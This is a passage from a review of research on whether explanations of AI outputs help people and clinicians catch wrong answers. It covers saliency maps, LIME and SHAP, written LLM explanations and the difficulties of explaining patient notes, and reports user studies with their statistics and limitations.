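Bastings and colleagues knew which tokens to look for. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested whether explanations would reveal a model's reliance on a spurious signal to someone who had no description of that signal. They first trained image classifiers, including some for medical scans, to rely on planted signals, and confirmed that the classifiers did so.

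The methods they tested were ineffective for this purpose, especially for signals such as a slight blur across the background. A blur has no specific location, so a map that highlights parts of an image can't display it clearly. Attributions also sometimes appeared to show that a classifier relied on a planted signal when it didn't. An auditor would then waste time on a fault that didn't exist, or wrongly accuse a developer.

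The experiments used images. Spurious signals may be easier to spot in text, where a person can read a suspicious word, but some are spread across a whole text, as a blur is across an image. A risk model might respond to the length of a note or to a department's habit of abbreviating, and attributions would then highlight many ordinary words. In the earlier cases where attributions exposed a fault, such as Ribeiro and colleagues' classifier that relied on "Posting", someone could see that the highlighted word had nothing to do with the task.

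Developers can reasonably use attributions to decide what to test next, but they should give the test results as evidence to whoever is holding them to account. An auditor shouldn't accept sensible-looking highlights as proof that a model doesn't have a particular fault, because an attribution method that misses the fault could produce the same highlights.

Auditors can measure how likely they are to miss a fault when using explanations only by planting faults, which requires permission to train a copy of the model. A hospital that uses a vendor's interface usually can't do this. A regulator could instead require the vendor to train several copies, plant faults in some of them, and give the explanations to examiners who don't know which copies are faulty. The vendor would then have to report how many faults the examiners found and how often they wrongly flagged a clean copy.

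## Experiments with people checking answers to questions

Someone who asks a system a question usually wants to know whether that one answer is right, whereas an auditor searches many outputs for a fault. To test whether explanations help people judge answers, researchers show them a mixture of right and wrong answers and ask them to accept or reject each one. Some people see explanations and others see only the answers. If every answer were right, any explanation that made people more trusting would seem to help.

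Even when a study mixes right and wrong answers, overall accuracy can mislead. Suppose that without an explanation, people accept 80% of right answers and 60% of wrong ones, and that an explanation raises both figures by ten percentage points.

| | Answer only | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 80% | 90% |
| Wrong answers accepted | 60% | 70% |
| Correct judgements if half the answers are right | 60% | 60% |
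| Correct judgements if 90% of the answers are right | 76% | 84% |

The explanation has made people more trusting but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. If the system is right 90% of the time, the accuracy of their judgements still rises by eight percentage points, and reporting only that figure would hide the rise in overreliance. Several of the experiments below therefore use equal numbers of right and wrong answers. Participants see far more errors than they would with a system accurate enough to be useful, so the acceptance rates don't predict how often people would accept answers in daily use.

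### Integrated gradients on BERT's answers

Pafla, Larson and Hancock (2024), in *Unraveling the Dilemma of AI Errors*, ran an experiment on checking answers, using attributions computed from the model that gave them. They recruited 136 people online. Each person judged eight answers without knowing that four were wrong, and anyone who judged all eight correctly earned a 50 pence bonus. The questions came from SQuAD, a collection in which every answer is a phrase from an accompanying passage. The passages were 125 to 175 words long, so people could check an answer by reading.

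BERT marks an answer by choosing its first and last tokens. The researchers calculated attributions for both tokens, averaged them, and highlighted the 15 words with the highest scores. They chose 15 because volunteers in an earlier stage had marked about that many words when explaining their own answers. One group saw highlights from integrated gradients, and another saw highlights from conservative LRP, a form of relevance propagation adapted to transformers. Other groups saw the volunteers' highlights, only the answer highlighted, or no highlights.

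| Highlights shown with the answer | Correct judgements | Share |
|---|---|---|
| None | 95 of 120 | 79.2% |
| Integrated gradients | 97 of 120 | 80.8% |
| Conservative LRP | 87 of 120 | 72.5% |
| Words marked by volunteers | 92 of 128 | 71.9% |
| The answer only | 86 of 120 | 71.7% |

The differences between the groups were not statistically significant (p = 0.28). People shown integrated gradients made two more correct judgements than people shown no explanation, which is no evidence of a benefit and only weak evidence against one. If the judgements were independent, a 95% confidence interval for the difference would run from about 8 percentage points worse to 12 better. The uncertainty is probably larger, because each group's 120 judgements came from only 15 people. Pafla and colleagues acknowledge that their study was too small to detect small effects or rule them out.

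Whether an answer was right affected people's acceptance of it much more than the type of explanation did. Across all the groups, including some that read written explanations, people accepted 515 of 544 right answers. They also accepted 261 of 544 wrong ones, almost half, even though they had the passage in front of them.

One question was what title Genghis Khan received posthumously. According to the passage, his son extended the title "Khagan" to him after his death, but BERT answered "Founder of the Yuan dynasty", and the LRP map highlighted "posthumously declared" just before that phrase. A careful reader might conclude that BERT had relied on the wrong "posthumously", while a hurried reader might accept the answer because the highlighted word matched the question. Either reaction is possible even if the map is perfectly faithful.

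Participants rated both kinds of machine-made map as less helpful than the volunteers' highlights or a highlight on the answer alone. The integrated gradients group took longer and did best, but its lead could easily be due to chance. Pafla and colleagues suggest that the unhelpful maps made people read more carefully, which would explain the lead if it is real.

People who trusted the system more made fewer correct judgements, with a correlation of −0.38. Half the answers were wrong, so distrust was a good strategy, and the correlation doesn't show that trust caused the mistakes. But it is a good example of why a vendor's survey of satisfied users is poor evidence that explanations help them. The researchers also noticed that they themselves thought well of a saliency map when it highlighted the words they would have chosen. They call this explanation confirmation bias, and it leads people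 to favour plausible explanations whether or not the answer is right.

Larger earlier experiments had also tested explanations in cases where the model was wrong. In *Does the Whole Exceed Its Parts?*, Bansal and colleagues used saliency maps for judging the sentiment of reviews, and explanations written by experts for multiple-choice questions from a law school admission test. González, Bansal and colleagues (2020) report in *Human Evaluation of Spoken vs. Visual Explanations for Open-Domain QA* that the explanations helped no more than displaying the model's confidence in either task, and made people more likely to accept wrong predictions. Feng and Boyd-Graber's 2019 study of expert and novice quiz players had more favourable results, but its players were given considerably more information than a saliency map provides. They saw the model's confidence and influential training examples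 as well as highlighted words.

### Evidence that people can read

González and colleagues tested explanations from a system that searched Wikipedia to answer questions people had typed into Google. Each explanation was the passage in which the system had found the answer. Such a passage is not an attribution, but it can give the user new information, unlike highlights on a text the user already has.

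The researchers hired 75 people for each version of the system, and each person judged 40 answers, half of them wrong. Accepting a right answer earned 15 cents, and accepting a wrong one took 15 cents off any bonus. The researchers had calibrated the system's confidence figures, adjusting them to match how often it was right.

| What people received with the answer | Spoken | On screen |
|---|---|---|
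| Nothing | 57.2% | not tested |
| Confidence | 68.1% | not tested |
| Confidence and one sentence of evidence | 75.6% | 74.7% |
| Confidence and a longer passage | 70.4% | 77.6% |
| Confidence and a summary written by a person | 71.3% | not tested |

Adding one spoken sentence to the confidence score raised the share of correct judgements by 7.5 percentage points, and acceptance of wrong answers fell from 40% to 34%. The longer passage worked well on a screen but much less well aloud, probably because listeners can't go back over a difficult phrase. A hospital that tested an explanation on screen couldn't assume that it would work as well through a voice assistant.

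Two features of the design favoured the explanations. No on-screen group saw only the system's confidence, so the 77.6% includes any benefit of reading on screen as well as the benefit of the evidence. The researchers also removed questions that the system answered correctly but with a passage that did not justify the answer. Real users would see such passages and might reject correct answers because of them.

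The evidence also misled people. In 60% to 65% of the mistakes, it looked relevant but didn't answer the question. When asked for the patron saint of adoptive parents, the system named Saint Anthony of Padua and quoted a sentence that described him as a Portuguese priest and friar but didn't mention adoption. Another answer was that baseball's National League had 30 teams. The quoted sentence gave 30 as the total for the National and American Leagues, with 15 in each, so people who accepted the answer had also been shown the correct one.

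Highlighting "30" and "National League" wouldn't have prevented this mistake, because the shared words were what misled people. The format proposed by Lamm, Palomaki and colleagues (2020), in *QED*, might, since it also shows how the words relate. For the question "who wrote the film howl's moving castle", a QED explanation has three parts:

1. It selects the sentence that says Hayao Miyazaki wrote and directed *Howl's Moving Castle*.
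2. It links "the film howl's moving castle" in the question to the title in the sentence.
3. It sets out the remaining inference: if someone wrote and directed a film, that person wrote it.

For the baseball question, a reader following these steps would have to compare "the National League" with "the National League and American League". Lamm and colleagues report that QED explanations significantly improved untrained raters' ability to spot a system's errors. González and colleagues call the improvement marginal and object that nobody compared it with the effect of showing raters the system's calibrated confidence. QED also covers only answers that a single sentence can support, which excluded 23% of the passages with a correct short answer in Lamm and colleagues' data. A QED explanation sets out why a passage supports an answer, which may differ from how the model found the answer.

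### Missing background and highlighted sentences

Sometimes the passage a model used to answer a question lacks information the user needs to check the answer. *What Else Do I Need to Know?* (Goyal, Briakou and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a question about which non-Swedish actress starred in *The Light Between Oceans*. The system answers "Alicia Vikander" and shows a passage about the film. To reject the answer, the user must know that Vikander is Swedish, which the passage doesn't mention.

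One experiment used questions that require two passages to answer. All 95 participants saw the passage containing the answer, and some also saw the missing background. Each person checked ten answers from a BERT model, seven of which were correct, roughly matching the model's accuracy.

| What people saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| One passage | 89% | 61% |
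| Both passages | 88% | 47% |
| Both passages, with key sentences highlighted | not compared here | 46% |

Background reduced overreliance by 14 points without making people reject more right answers. Overall accuracy rose only from 73% to 77%. This increase was not statistically significant, partly because each person saw just three wrong answers. People's confidence in their mistakes also rose, from 3.55 to 3.89 on a five-point scale, but this result (p = 0.03) did not meet the stricter 0.01 threshold the researchers used to account for multiple tests.

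Highlighting made almost no difference. The people who compiled the question collection had marked the highlighted sentences as essential, so the highlights were close to ideal for checking an answer. Because they were human annotations rather than attributions computed from BERT, the result doesn't show that attributions fail. It does weaken the idea that people miss errors mainly because they can't find the relevant sentence. That sentence may have been easy to find, since there were only two short passages.

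Another group sometimes saw background that was on the right topic but useless for checking the answer. They accepted 93% of correct answers when the background was useful and 74% when it was useless. Irrelevant material can therefore make people doubt a correct answer. An attribution that highlights irrelevant words might do the same, though Goyal and colleagues didn't test one.

### Written explanations from chatbots

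A chatbot can write a reason for its answer without anyone computing an attribution. Pafla and colleagues tested a version of this by giving ChatGPT each passage, question and answer, and instructing it to explain why the answer was correct, even when it was wrong. ChatGPT hadn't produced the answers, so its text couldn't describe how the answering model worked.

People who read ChatGPT's explanations made 81 correct judgements out of 120, compared with 87 for people who saw no explanation and 92 for people who read explanations written by volunteers. These differences were not statistically significant either. The groups with written explanations judged different, slightly harder questions from the groups with saliency maps, so the experiment can't show which format works better.

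Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, studied written explanations on a larger scale. First they watched 16 people use ChatGPT to answer factual and mathematical questions. ChatGPT's first answer was wrong in 13 cases, and the person ended up agreeing with it in nine of them. When the researchers asked people to repeat the tasks using follow-up prompts, such as a request for a step-by-step explanation, only three of 47 final answers changed.

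Then 308 people each answered eight yes-or-no or either-or questions with help from a fictional assistant called Theta. GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT in mid-2024, wrote the explanations in advance, and Perplexity, an AI search engine, supplied the links to sources. Theta was right half the time. The last column below averages how often people judged correctly when Theta was right and when it was wrong.

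| Theta's response | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Correct judgements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% |
| Answer and explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% |
| Answer and sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% |
| Answer, explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% |

Explanations made people more likely to accept both right and wrong answers, and Kim and colleagues report no significant difference between the two increases. Sources made people more likely to accept right answers and less likely to accept wrong ones. The overall figures are low because the researchers had selected questions that most people got wrong without help. This is also why people who saw only the answer accepted more wrong answers than right ones.

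People rated how well each response justified its answer on a seven-point scale. Explanations of right answers averaged 5.52 and explanations of wrong answers 5.51, so the ratings gave almost no indication of whether an answer was wrong. People were less likely to want to ask a follow-up question about a wrong answer when it came with an explanation (28%, compared with 65% without one). The experiment used GPT-4o, which is no longer a leading model, but it measured how people respond to wrong answers, not how often a model gives them.

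Adding an explanation to the sources raised acceptance of wrong answers from 68.2% to 76.9%, which undid most of the sources' benefit. This is a problem for chatbots that surround their links with fluent text. The sources in the experiment were real, relevant and mostly accurate. Users of commercial chatbots can't assume this about the sources they get.

Most participants (189 of 308) never opened a source. When Theta was wrong, people who opened at least one link answered correctly 37% of the time and accepted the wrong answer the other 63%. People who had links but ignored them answered correctly 24% of the time. Careful people may be more likely to click, so the links may not explain the whole difference. A court would have good reason to ask how many users checked the answers if a company told it that they could check every one.

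People accepted 69.7% of the wrong answers whose explanations contradicted themselves, compared with 83.3% of those whose explanations were consistent. Three of the twelve explanations of wrong answers were contradictory. One included the claim that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which is about half. The contradictions arose naturally in three particular questions, so something else about those questions could have contributed to the difference. Users cannot find such contradictions in a saliency map, because it contains scores rather than statements.

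### Mazes and the cost of checking

*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2023) argues that people accept wrong answers partly because checking them is too much work. If reading an explanation takes as much effort as answering the question, many people will do neither. The researchers predicted that an explanation would reduce overreliance when the task is hard and the explanation is easy to check, and they tested this in five studies with 731 people.

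Participants had to find which of four exits a maze led to. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. In some conditions it also highlighted a path to that exit, and when the suggestion was wrong, the path went through a wall. People could therefore check a suggestion by following the path.

The highlighted path made no detectable difference to overreliance with small and medium mazes. With the largest, which measured 50 by 50 squares, it reduced overreliance and improved accuracy. Solving a maze of that size without help is slow, but checking whether the highlighted path crosses a wall is much quicker. The researchers had preregistered their predictions about overreliance, including an effect for medium mazes that didn't appear. The gain in accuracy came from an exploratory analysis.

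They then kept the mazes the same but made the explanation harder to use by giving the path as written directions, such as "left, up, right, up", which people had to trace themselves. Overreliance was higher with written directions than with the highlighted path, and no different from when there was no explanation. In a small exploratory test, the path turned blue after it crossed a wall, and none of the 15 people who saw this version accepted a wrong suggestion. People also accepted fewer wrong suggestions when a correct answer earned 50 cents than when it earned one cent.

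These results are good evidence against the view that explanations inevitably increase overreliance, but they apply less easily to attributions. A path from start to exit that crosses no walls proves that the exit is right, and every wrong path in the experiment contained a visible mistake. A saliency map doesn't show whether the answer is right, and the highlights for a wrong answer can look entirely sensible, as "posthumously declared" did for Genghis Khan. The blue line also marked the error itself, which real software could do only if it had already located the error.

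### Whether explanations must let people verify the answer

Fok and Weld proposed a general account of such results in their 2023 paper *In Search of Verifiability*. As Goyal and colleagues summarise it, explanations are most valuable when they give people what they need to judge whether a prediction is correct. Explanations of the model's internal reasoning rarely do this. On this view, even a perfectly faithful attribution would usually not help, because knowing that a word influenced an answer doesn't establish that the answer is true.

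The experiments that gave people evidence mostly fit the thesis. Background passages, quoted sentences and links to sources all gave people something to check the answer against, and all made them less likely to accept wrong answers. The maze studies support the thesis more directly, because the researchers varied how easily people could check the same path. The result for integrated gradients is also consistent with the thesis, but that study is a weak test because it can't rule out a 12-point benefit.

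In González and colleagues' experiment, calibrated confidence raised correct judgements from 57.2% to 68.1%, although it gave people no means of checking answers. It helped because it was lower when the system was more likely to be wrong. Fok and Weld could reply that a confidence score isn't an explanation, but an explanation could help in the same way. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights punctuation whenever it is wrong, which would warn users without helping them verify anything. Researchers would still have to show that real saliency maps look different when the model is wrong.

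The thesis also risks becoming circular if researchers decide that an explanation allowed verification only after seeing that it helped. The Saint Anthony sentence gave people enough reason to doubt the answer, and the baseball sentence contained the correct answer, yet many people accepted the wrong answer in each case. For a fair test, researchers would first measure how quickly and accurately people can check an answer using the explanation, then test whether this predicts overreliance.

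Whether attributions can pass such a test may depend on the length of the text. Pafla and colleagues suggest that saliency maps might help people navigate longer texts, since a 175-word passage is quick to read in full. When someone checks a chatbot's answer against a 200-page patient file, most of the effort could go into finding the sentence about a penicillin allergy. A method such as ContextCite, which scores sentences by their effect on the answer, might lead the reader straight to it. But if the answer failed to take the allergy into account, the sentence would probably score close to zero, and a reader who checked only the highlights would miss it. An experiment on long documents would need to include such omissions and compare the highlights with an ordinary search for the word "allergy".

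## Experiments with clinicians making decisions

Most of the experiments below tested explanations of models that analyse scans, photographs or tables of measurements, and none gave clinicians an attribution computed from a language model. Their results may therefore not apply to highlighted patient notes, which could help clinicians more or less than the explanations tested. A heat map on a scan shows which area affected the output but not which feature of that area mattered, whereas a highlighted word such as "breathless" names something a doctor can assess. But a doctor can see immediately that a highlight on a scan lies outside the lungs, while a highlighted "pain" in a note looks sensible even if the model failed to account for the "no" before it.

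Clinicians often do better with advice from a good model, even without an explanation. Suppose doctors diagnose 70% of cases correctly alone, 80% with a model's prediction, and 80% with the prediction and a heat map. If a trial compared only doctors working alone with doctors given both, the heat map would seem to help, even though the entire gain came from the prediction.

### Accepting a recommendation

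*Comparison of SHAP and clinician friendly explanations* (2025) tested a system that advises on blood products before surgery. Sixty-three surgeons and physicians who had prescribed such products made decisions about short case descriptions, before and after seeing the system's advice. The advice came alone, with SHAP scores, or with SHAP scores and a clinical explanation. Clinicians accepted the advice most when it included the clinical explanation. Higher acceptance was associated with higher ratings for trust, satisfaction and usability.

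This suggests that clinicians find SHAP scores less persuasive than explanations in clinical terms. But the most successful version included both, so the trial can't show whether the clinical explanation would have worked as well without SHAP.

How often clinicians accept a system's recommendations doesn't show whether their decisions are accurate. Suppose a surgeon plans to order two units of blood and the system recommends four. Changing the order helps if the patient needs four units, but leads to an unnecessary transfusion if the patient needs only two. Researchers measuring acceptance would count the change as a success in both cases. A surgeon who accepted every recommendation would be exactly as accurate as the system, and her review would catch none of its mistakes.

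Clinicians can also do harm by rejecting a model's advice too often. Rezaeian, Asan and Bayrak (2024), in *The Impact of AI Explanations on Clinicians' Trust and Diagnostic Accuracy*, asked 28 clinicians, mostly radiologists, to classify breast images as healthy, benign or malignant. The model was 81% accurate, but clinicians who saw its diagnosis without an explanation were right only 73.6% of the time. If the model did as well on the images in the experiment, the clinicians would have done better by always agreeing with it. Accepting the model's advice more often helps only if clinicians mostly change their answers when the model is right and they are wrong.

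### Adding an explanation to a prediction

Several experiments compared showing clinicians a prediction alone with showing them a prediction and an explanation. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. They worked first without AI, then with a model's prediction, and finally with both the prediction and a saliency map from SmoothGrad. In *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence* (2025), ten sonographers estimated the age of a fetus from ultrasound images in three similar stages. The explanations they saw were based on prototypes, which are typical examples for comparison.

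Rezaeian and colleagues first showed clinicians only the diagnosis. They then added, in steps, the probability of each diagnosis, the suspected location of the tumour, and a version that distinguished areas of high and low confidence.

*Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) randomly assigned 153 primary care physicians to receive one of four kinds of advice about photographs of skin diseases. One group saw only the model's prediction and confidence. The other three groups also saw either a heat map, similar images with the same diagnosis, or a written explanation from GPT-4V, a version of GPT-4 that can read images.

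| Participants | Explanation | Prediction alone | Prediction and explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35 neurosurgeons | Saliency map | 87.7% correct | 88.5% correct |
| 10 sonographers | Prototypes | Average error of 15.7 days | Average error of 14.3 days |
| 28 breast cancer clinicians | Probabilities and tumour location | 73.6% correct | 66.3% correct |
| 153 primary care physicians, in four groups | Written explanation | 25.8 points better than unaided | 17.7 points better than unaided |

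The predictions produced most of the improvement over unaided work. The neurosurgeons were right 82.5% of the time without AI. The prediction added 5.2 percentage points and the saliency map another 0.8. The sonographers' average error without AI was 23.5 days. The prediction reduced it by 7.8 days and the explanation by another 1.4. Neither gain from the explanations was statistically significant, though ten sonographers are too few to rule out a useful effect.

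HospiMedica's *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis* (2026) covered the dermatology experiment when *Nature Medicine* published it in August 2026, and reported that clinicians performed best with the prediction alone. Their average accuracy was highest in that condition, but the 8.1-point gap between the prediction alone and the written explanation was not statistically significant (p = 0.27; 95% confidence interval from about 21 points worse with the explanation to 4 points better). The result doesn't support the claim that a written explanation improves accuracy, but it doesn't establish that one lowers it either.

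The drop in the breast cancer experiment was significant (p = 0.005), but the design makes it hard to interpret. All the clinicians went through the conditions in the same order and had already judged 30 images before the tumour locations appeared, so fatigue or a harder set of images could have contributed to the drop. The locations also came from a separate network that outlines suspicious areas before the classifier examines the image, so they weren't an attribution of the classifier's output. Clinicians found the most detailed version harder to understand than the bare diagnosis and took longer over it.

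Explanations had a more consistent effect on confidence. The sonographers became more confident with explanations, but their trust in the model and reliance on it didn't change significantly. In the dermatology experiment, physicians' confidence rose significantly only with heat maps and written explanations, but the average gain in accuracy was largest without either. A more confident doctor may be less likely to seek a second opinion or another test, so a rise in confidence without a rise in accuracy could put patients at risk.

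Written explanations raised the correlation between the physicians' confidence and their accuracy to 0.49, from 0.08 without AI. A doctor who is less confident when she is wrong can better judge when to refer a patient to a specialist. Xu and colleagues suggest that physicians were wary of the written explanations and therefore thought harder about them.

### Explanations built from medical knowledge

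Two studies of melanoma had more favourable results. The system in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (2023) was trained on 3,611 skin images in which 14 dermatologists had marked and explained the signs they saw. It diagnoses melanoma if it finds at least two recognised characteristics of the disease, then lists them and marks where they appear. In the study, 116 clinicians diagnosed images first without the system, then with its diagnoses, and then with its explanations too. According to the published version, the explanations significantly increased dermatologists' confidence and their trust in the system.

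In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (2024), 76 dermatologists also made more accurate diagnoses with explanations than with predictions alone (p = 0.013). This is good evidence that an explanation can help experts beyond the prediction.

The study of the 2023 system is weaker evidence for attributions, because a doctor can't check a SHAP score for a word the way a dermatologist can check the characteristics that system lists. Those characteristics are a step in reaching the diagnosis. If the system reports two signs and the dermatologist can see that one is absent, the system's own rule no longer supports melanoma.

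He, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes*, used a method closer to SHAP. Their model uses tables of test results, medication and earlier doses to recommend insulin doses for hospital patients. The explanation scores pairs of factors as well as single ones. Applied to the invented note "no pain", the method would therefore score the two words together as well as separately.

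The researchers also fitted the scores to medical knowledge as well as to the model:

quantity to minimise = misfit to the model + λ × conflict with medical rules

Three experts reviewed the explanations, and engineers turned their objections into further rules until the experts agreed that the explanations matched medical common sense. With the finished system, junior clinicians chose insulin doses significantly more accurately, while senior clinicians' accuracy barely changed. Both groups became more confident.

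The gain for junior clinicians is encouraging, but the system gives them a recommended dose as well as an explanation, so the result doesn't show how much the explanation contributed. The medical rules also make the explanations more plausible at the expense of faithfulness, so they could hide a medically absurd reason for a dose. An auditor would need the unadjusted scores to detect this.

### Written reasoning from GPT-4

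The trial closest to testing explanations of a language model used written reasoning, not attributions. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave 101 American radiologists 20 cases, each with a short description and at least one scan. A control group worked without AI, and three other groups saw different outputs from GPT-4.

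| GPT-4's output | Correct diagnoses by GPT-4 | Radiologists' gain over the control group |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis with little or no explanation | 75% | 5.0 points |
| Five possible diagnoses with short justifications | 65% for the first choice | 2.5 points |
| Diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 12.2 points |

Only step-by-step reasoning produced a statistically significant gain. It also beat the diagnosis with little or no explanation by 7.2 points (p = 0.04). The trial was randomised, and the participants were specialists who averaged more than 13 years of medical experience.

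Part of the advantage could come from better advice, because the prompt that produced the reasoning also led GPT-4 to one more correct diagnosis in 20 cases. Spitzer and colleagues found that the advantage remained when they adjusted for whether GPT-4 was right. When they looked only at cases where all three outputs were equally right or equally wrong, the reasoning no longer made a significant difference. They note that this second check excludes some of the cases where the format could have mattered most.

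They conclude that the reasoning helped radiologists identify and correct GPT-4's errors, but their figures for wrong advice don't clearly support that. When both the diagnosis and its explanation were wrong, radiologists followed the advice 30.4% of the time with step-by-step reasoning and 30.6% with the diagnosis and little or no explanation. The reasoning may instead have persuaded them to accept correct diagnoses they would otherwise have rejected. A longer explanation could also do harm. When given five possible diagnoses, radiologists followed a wrong first choice 80.0% of the time if its explanation was also wrong.

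### When the model is wrong

*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested whether image-based explanations protect clinicians from a systematically biased model. The Hospitalist reports that 226 clinicians saw predictions with explanations and 231 saw predictions only, making this the largest of these trials. The participants were hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states. They read nine descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure and assessed them for pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease.

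*Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* found that clinicians' diagnostic accuracy was 4.4% higher with an ordinary model and explanations than without AI, a gain that includes the benefit of the predictions. With a biased model, accuracy was 11.3% lower than without AI, and the explanations did not mitigate this harm.

This is serious evidence against relying on clinicians to notice a model's bias from its explanations. For an explanation to help, a clinician must see that the highlighted feature is irrelevant, conclude that the prediction is unreliable, and reach a better diagnosis. Even a faithful explanation can fail if she doesn't complete all three steps. A hospital that displays explanations therefore still needs to test its model for bias before clinicians use it.

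In a 2022 experiment, 220 American physicians each read eight chest radiographs with advice that was wrong for two of the radiographs. Some physicians saw a local explanation, which put boxes around the regions that supposedly led to the advice. Others saw a typical image of the suggested disease, which the researchers called a global explanation.

| Advice | Correct diagnoses with boxes | Correct diagnoses with a typical image |
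|---|---|---|
| Right | 92.8% | 85.3% |
| Wrong | 23.6% | 26.1% |

Boxes led to significantly better diagnoses when the advice was right, and physicians spent less time on the advice. When the advice was wrong, the difference in diagnoses was not significant. With boxes, physicians agreed more readily with both right and wrong advice, but their ratings of its usefulness didn't reflect this. Radiologists had drawn the boxes by hand to imitate a good system, so the experiment measured how physicians react to plausible highlights. It had no group without explanations, so it can't show whether either kind of explanation was better than advice alone.

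Xu and colleagues describe the primary care physicians in the dermatology experiment as resilient because wrong predictions hardly changed their accuracy, whatever explanation they saw. That description may be too generous, because only 11.5% of their first diagnoses were correct without AI, so wrong advice could not lower their accuracy much. A physician who replaced her own wrong diagnosis with the model's wrong one would look resilient by this measure.

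In a separate test, 623 people without medical training tried to distinguish melanoma from harmless moles, and their starting accuracy was higher. Wrong predictions lowered it by 14.6 points with no explanation, 15.3 with a heat map and 21.1 with a written explanation. The heat map, which is the closest of these to an attribution, therefore made little difference to how much accuracy fell.

The model's own confidence might also serve as a warning. Rezaeian, Bayrak and Asan (2025), in *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems*, found that breast cancer clinicians trusted predictions less, agreed with them less and took longer over them when the model's confidence was below 90%. These reactions are sensible if the model makes more errors when its confidence is low. The paper also concludes that high confidence led to overreliance and lowered accuracy. However, accuracy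 was 1.5 points lower with high confidence (p = 0.020) and 8.7 points lower with low confidence (p = 0.675), and it is puzzling that only the much smaller drop is statistically significant. The conclusion needs confirmation from another experiment.

### Differences between clinicians

Although the average error fell by 1.4 days, some of the ten sonographers did worse with explanations than with predictions alone. The same average would result if, for example, six sonographers improved by five days each and four got worse by four days each. In that case, a hospital that looked only at the average might introduce the explanations for everyone and make four people's estimates less accurate.

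Seniority doesn't reliably predict who will benefit. He and colleagues' insulin system helped junior clinicians but barely helped senior ones. In the 2024 melanoma study, however, the gain from explanations was almost unrelated to dermatologists' experience (correlation −0.08).

Xu and colleagues found more deference to the model among 320 medical students than among the physicians. They counted people as deferential if they were never right when the model was wrong. Each person saw only two or three wrong predictions, so this measure partly reflects skill. A physician with an 11.5% chance of diagnosing each case correctly would get two in a row wrong 78% of the time even if she ignored the model. Unsurprisingly, "deferential" physicians also did worse without AI, and a hospital shouldn't use the label to judge individual doctors.

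The timing of the AI's advice may also matter. Some physicians gave their own diagnosis before seeing the model's, while others saw the model's first. Among those given written explanations, the share classed as deferential was 19 percentage points higher when the model's diagnosis came first. The order made no significant difference to final accuracy, but Xu and colleagues recommend having clinicians commit to a diagnosis before they see the AI's advice. This would also record the doctor's initial diagnosis, so a tribunal could see whether she changed it after seeing the advice.

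## Explanations of patient notes, and what clinicians say of them

The evidence about attributions on patient notes comes from computational tests and from asking clinicians what they think.

### Why notes are hard to explain

Patient notes are long, and the part that matters is often very short. Beckh, Studeny and colleagues (2025), in *The Anatomy of Evidence*, analysed hospital records in which professional coders had marked the evidence for each diagnosis. The documents averaged about 2,000 words, and a typical piece of evidence was two tokens long. Many BERT models accept at most 512 tokens. Şerbetci, Blüher and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining care need assessment surveys*, trained one on German applications for long-term care benefits. The model's average F1 score was 50 when they cut each text off at 512 tokens, compared with 65 for the full text and 59 for a simple model that counts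 words. An attribution for a shortened note has no scores for the missing part, so a doctor could mistake text the model never received for text that didn't matter.

Notes also record what a patient doesn't have. In "no fever, cough or chest pain", the "no" applies to all three symptoms, but a list of word scores can't show that.

Patient notes use different wordings and abbreviations for the same fact. In the records Beckh and colleagues analysed, coders marked 133 mentions of high blood pressure in only eight wordings, including "hypertension" and "HTN", and 20 mentions of a history of smoking in 19 wordings. An abbreviation can also have several meanings. "MS" might be multiple sclerosis, mitral stenosis or morphine sulfate, and a highlight doesn't show which meaning the model used.

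Copied text also makes explanations of patient notes harder to interpret. Staff can paste yesterday's note into today's, so "on oxygen" may still appear days after a patient stopped needing it. Because LIME gives repeated words a single score, it can't show whether the model relied on a current statement or an old one.

Many medical concepts span several words or tokens. If "chronic", "kidney" and "disease" get separate scores, a doctor can learn almost nothing from a high score for "disease".

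### Trivial words among the highlights

Miok, Klemen and colleagues (2025), in *Challenges in Explaining Pretrained Clinical Text Classifiers*, trained a model on 467 discharge summaries of patients with kidney stones to predict whether a patient's stay was longer than the median. They ran LIME on 20 summaries and collected the ten highest-scoring tokens from each. The most frequent included underscores, numbers, "no", "and" and "Your". After they filtered out tokens like these, the list contained medical terms such as "pain", "blood" and "ureteral".

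The filtered list looks better, but it could mislead a doctor. Without "no", a statement that the patient has no pain becomes a highlight on "pain". The other removed tokens may also have influenced the model's prediction. In a separate test, removing LIME's top one or two tokens usually lowered the model's confidence sharply, much more than removing random tokens did. A model trained on so few summaries could easily have learned to rely on incidental formatting, and an engineer would want to know that.

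Removing tokens beyond the third or fourth had little further effect, so a display of ten highlighted words would include six or seven that hardly mattered to the prediction.

Miok and colleagues also wrote an artificial note about a patient with chest pain and made 500 versions with words missing. For 86 of them, the model put the probability of a long stay above 0.75. One of these began "Patient a 65-year-old with type diabetes" and contained little more than fragments. Miok and colleagues regard this as a fundamental flaw in methods that alter the text. The example is weaker evidence than it looks, because the fragments still mentioned diabetes, chronic disease and nitroglycerin, and a model might reasonably predict a long stay from those. The model had also been trained only on patients with kidney stones, so even the complete note was unlike its training data.

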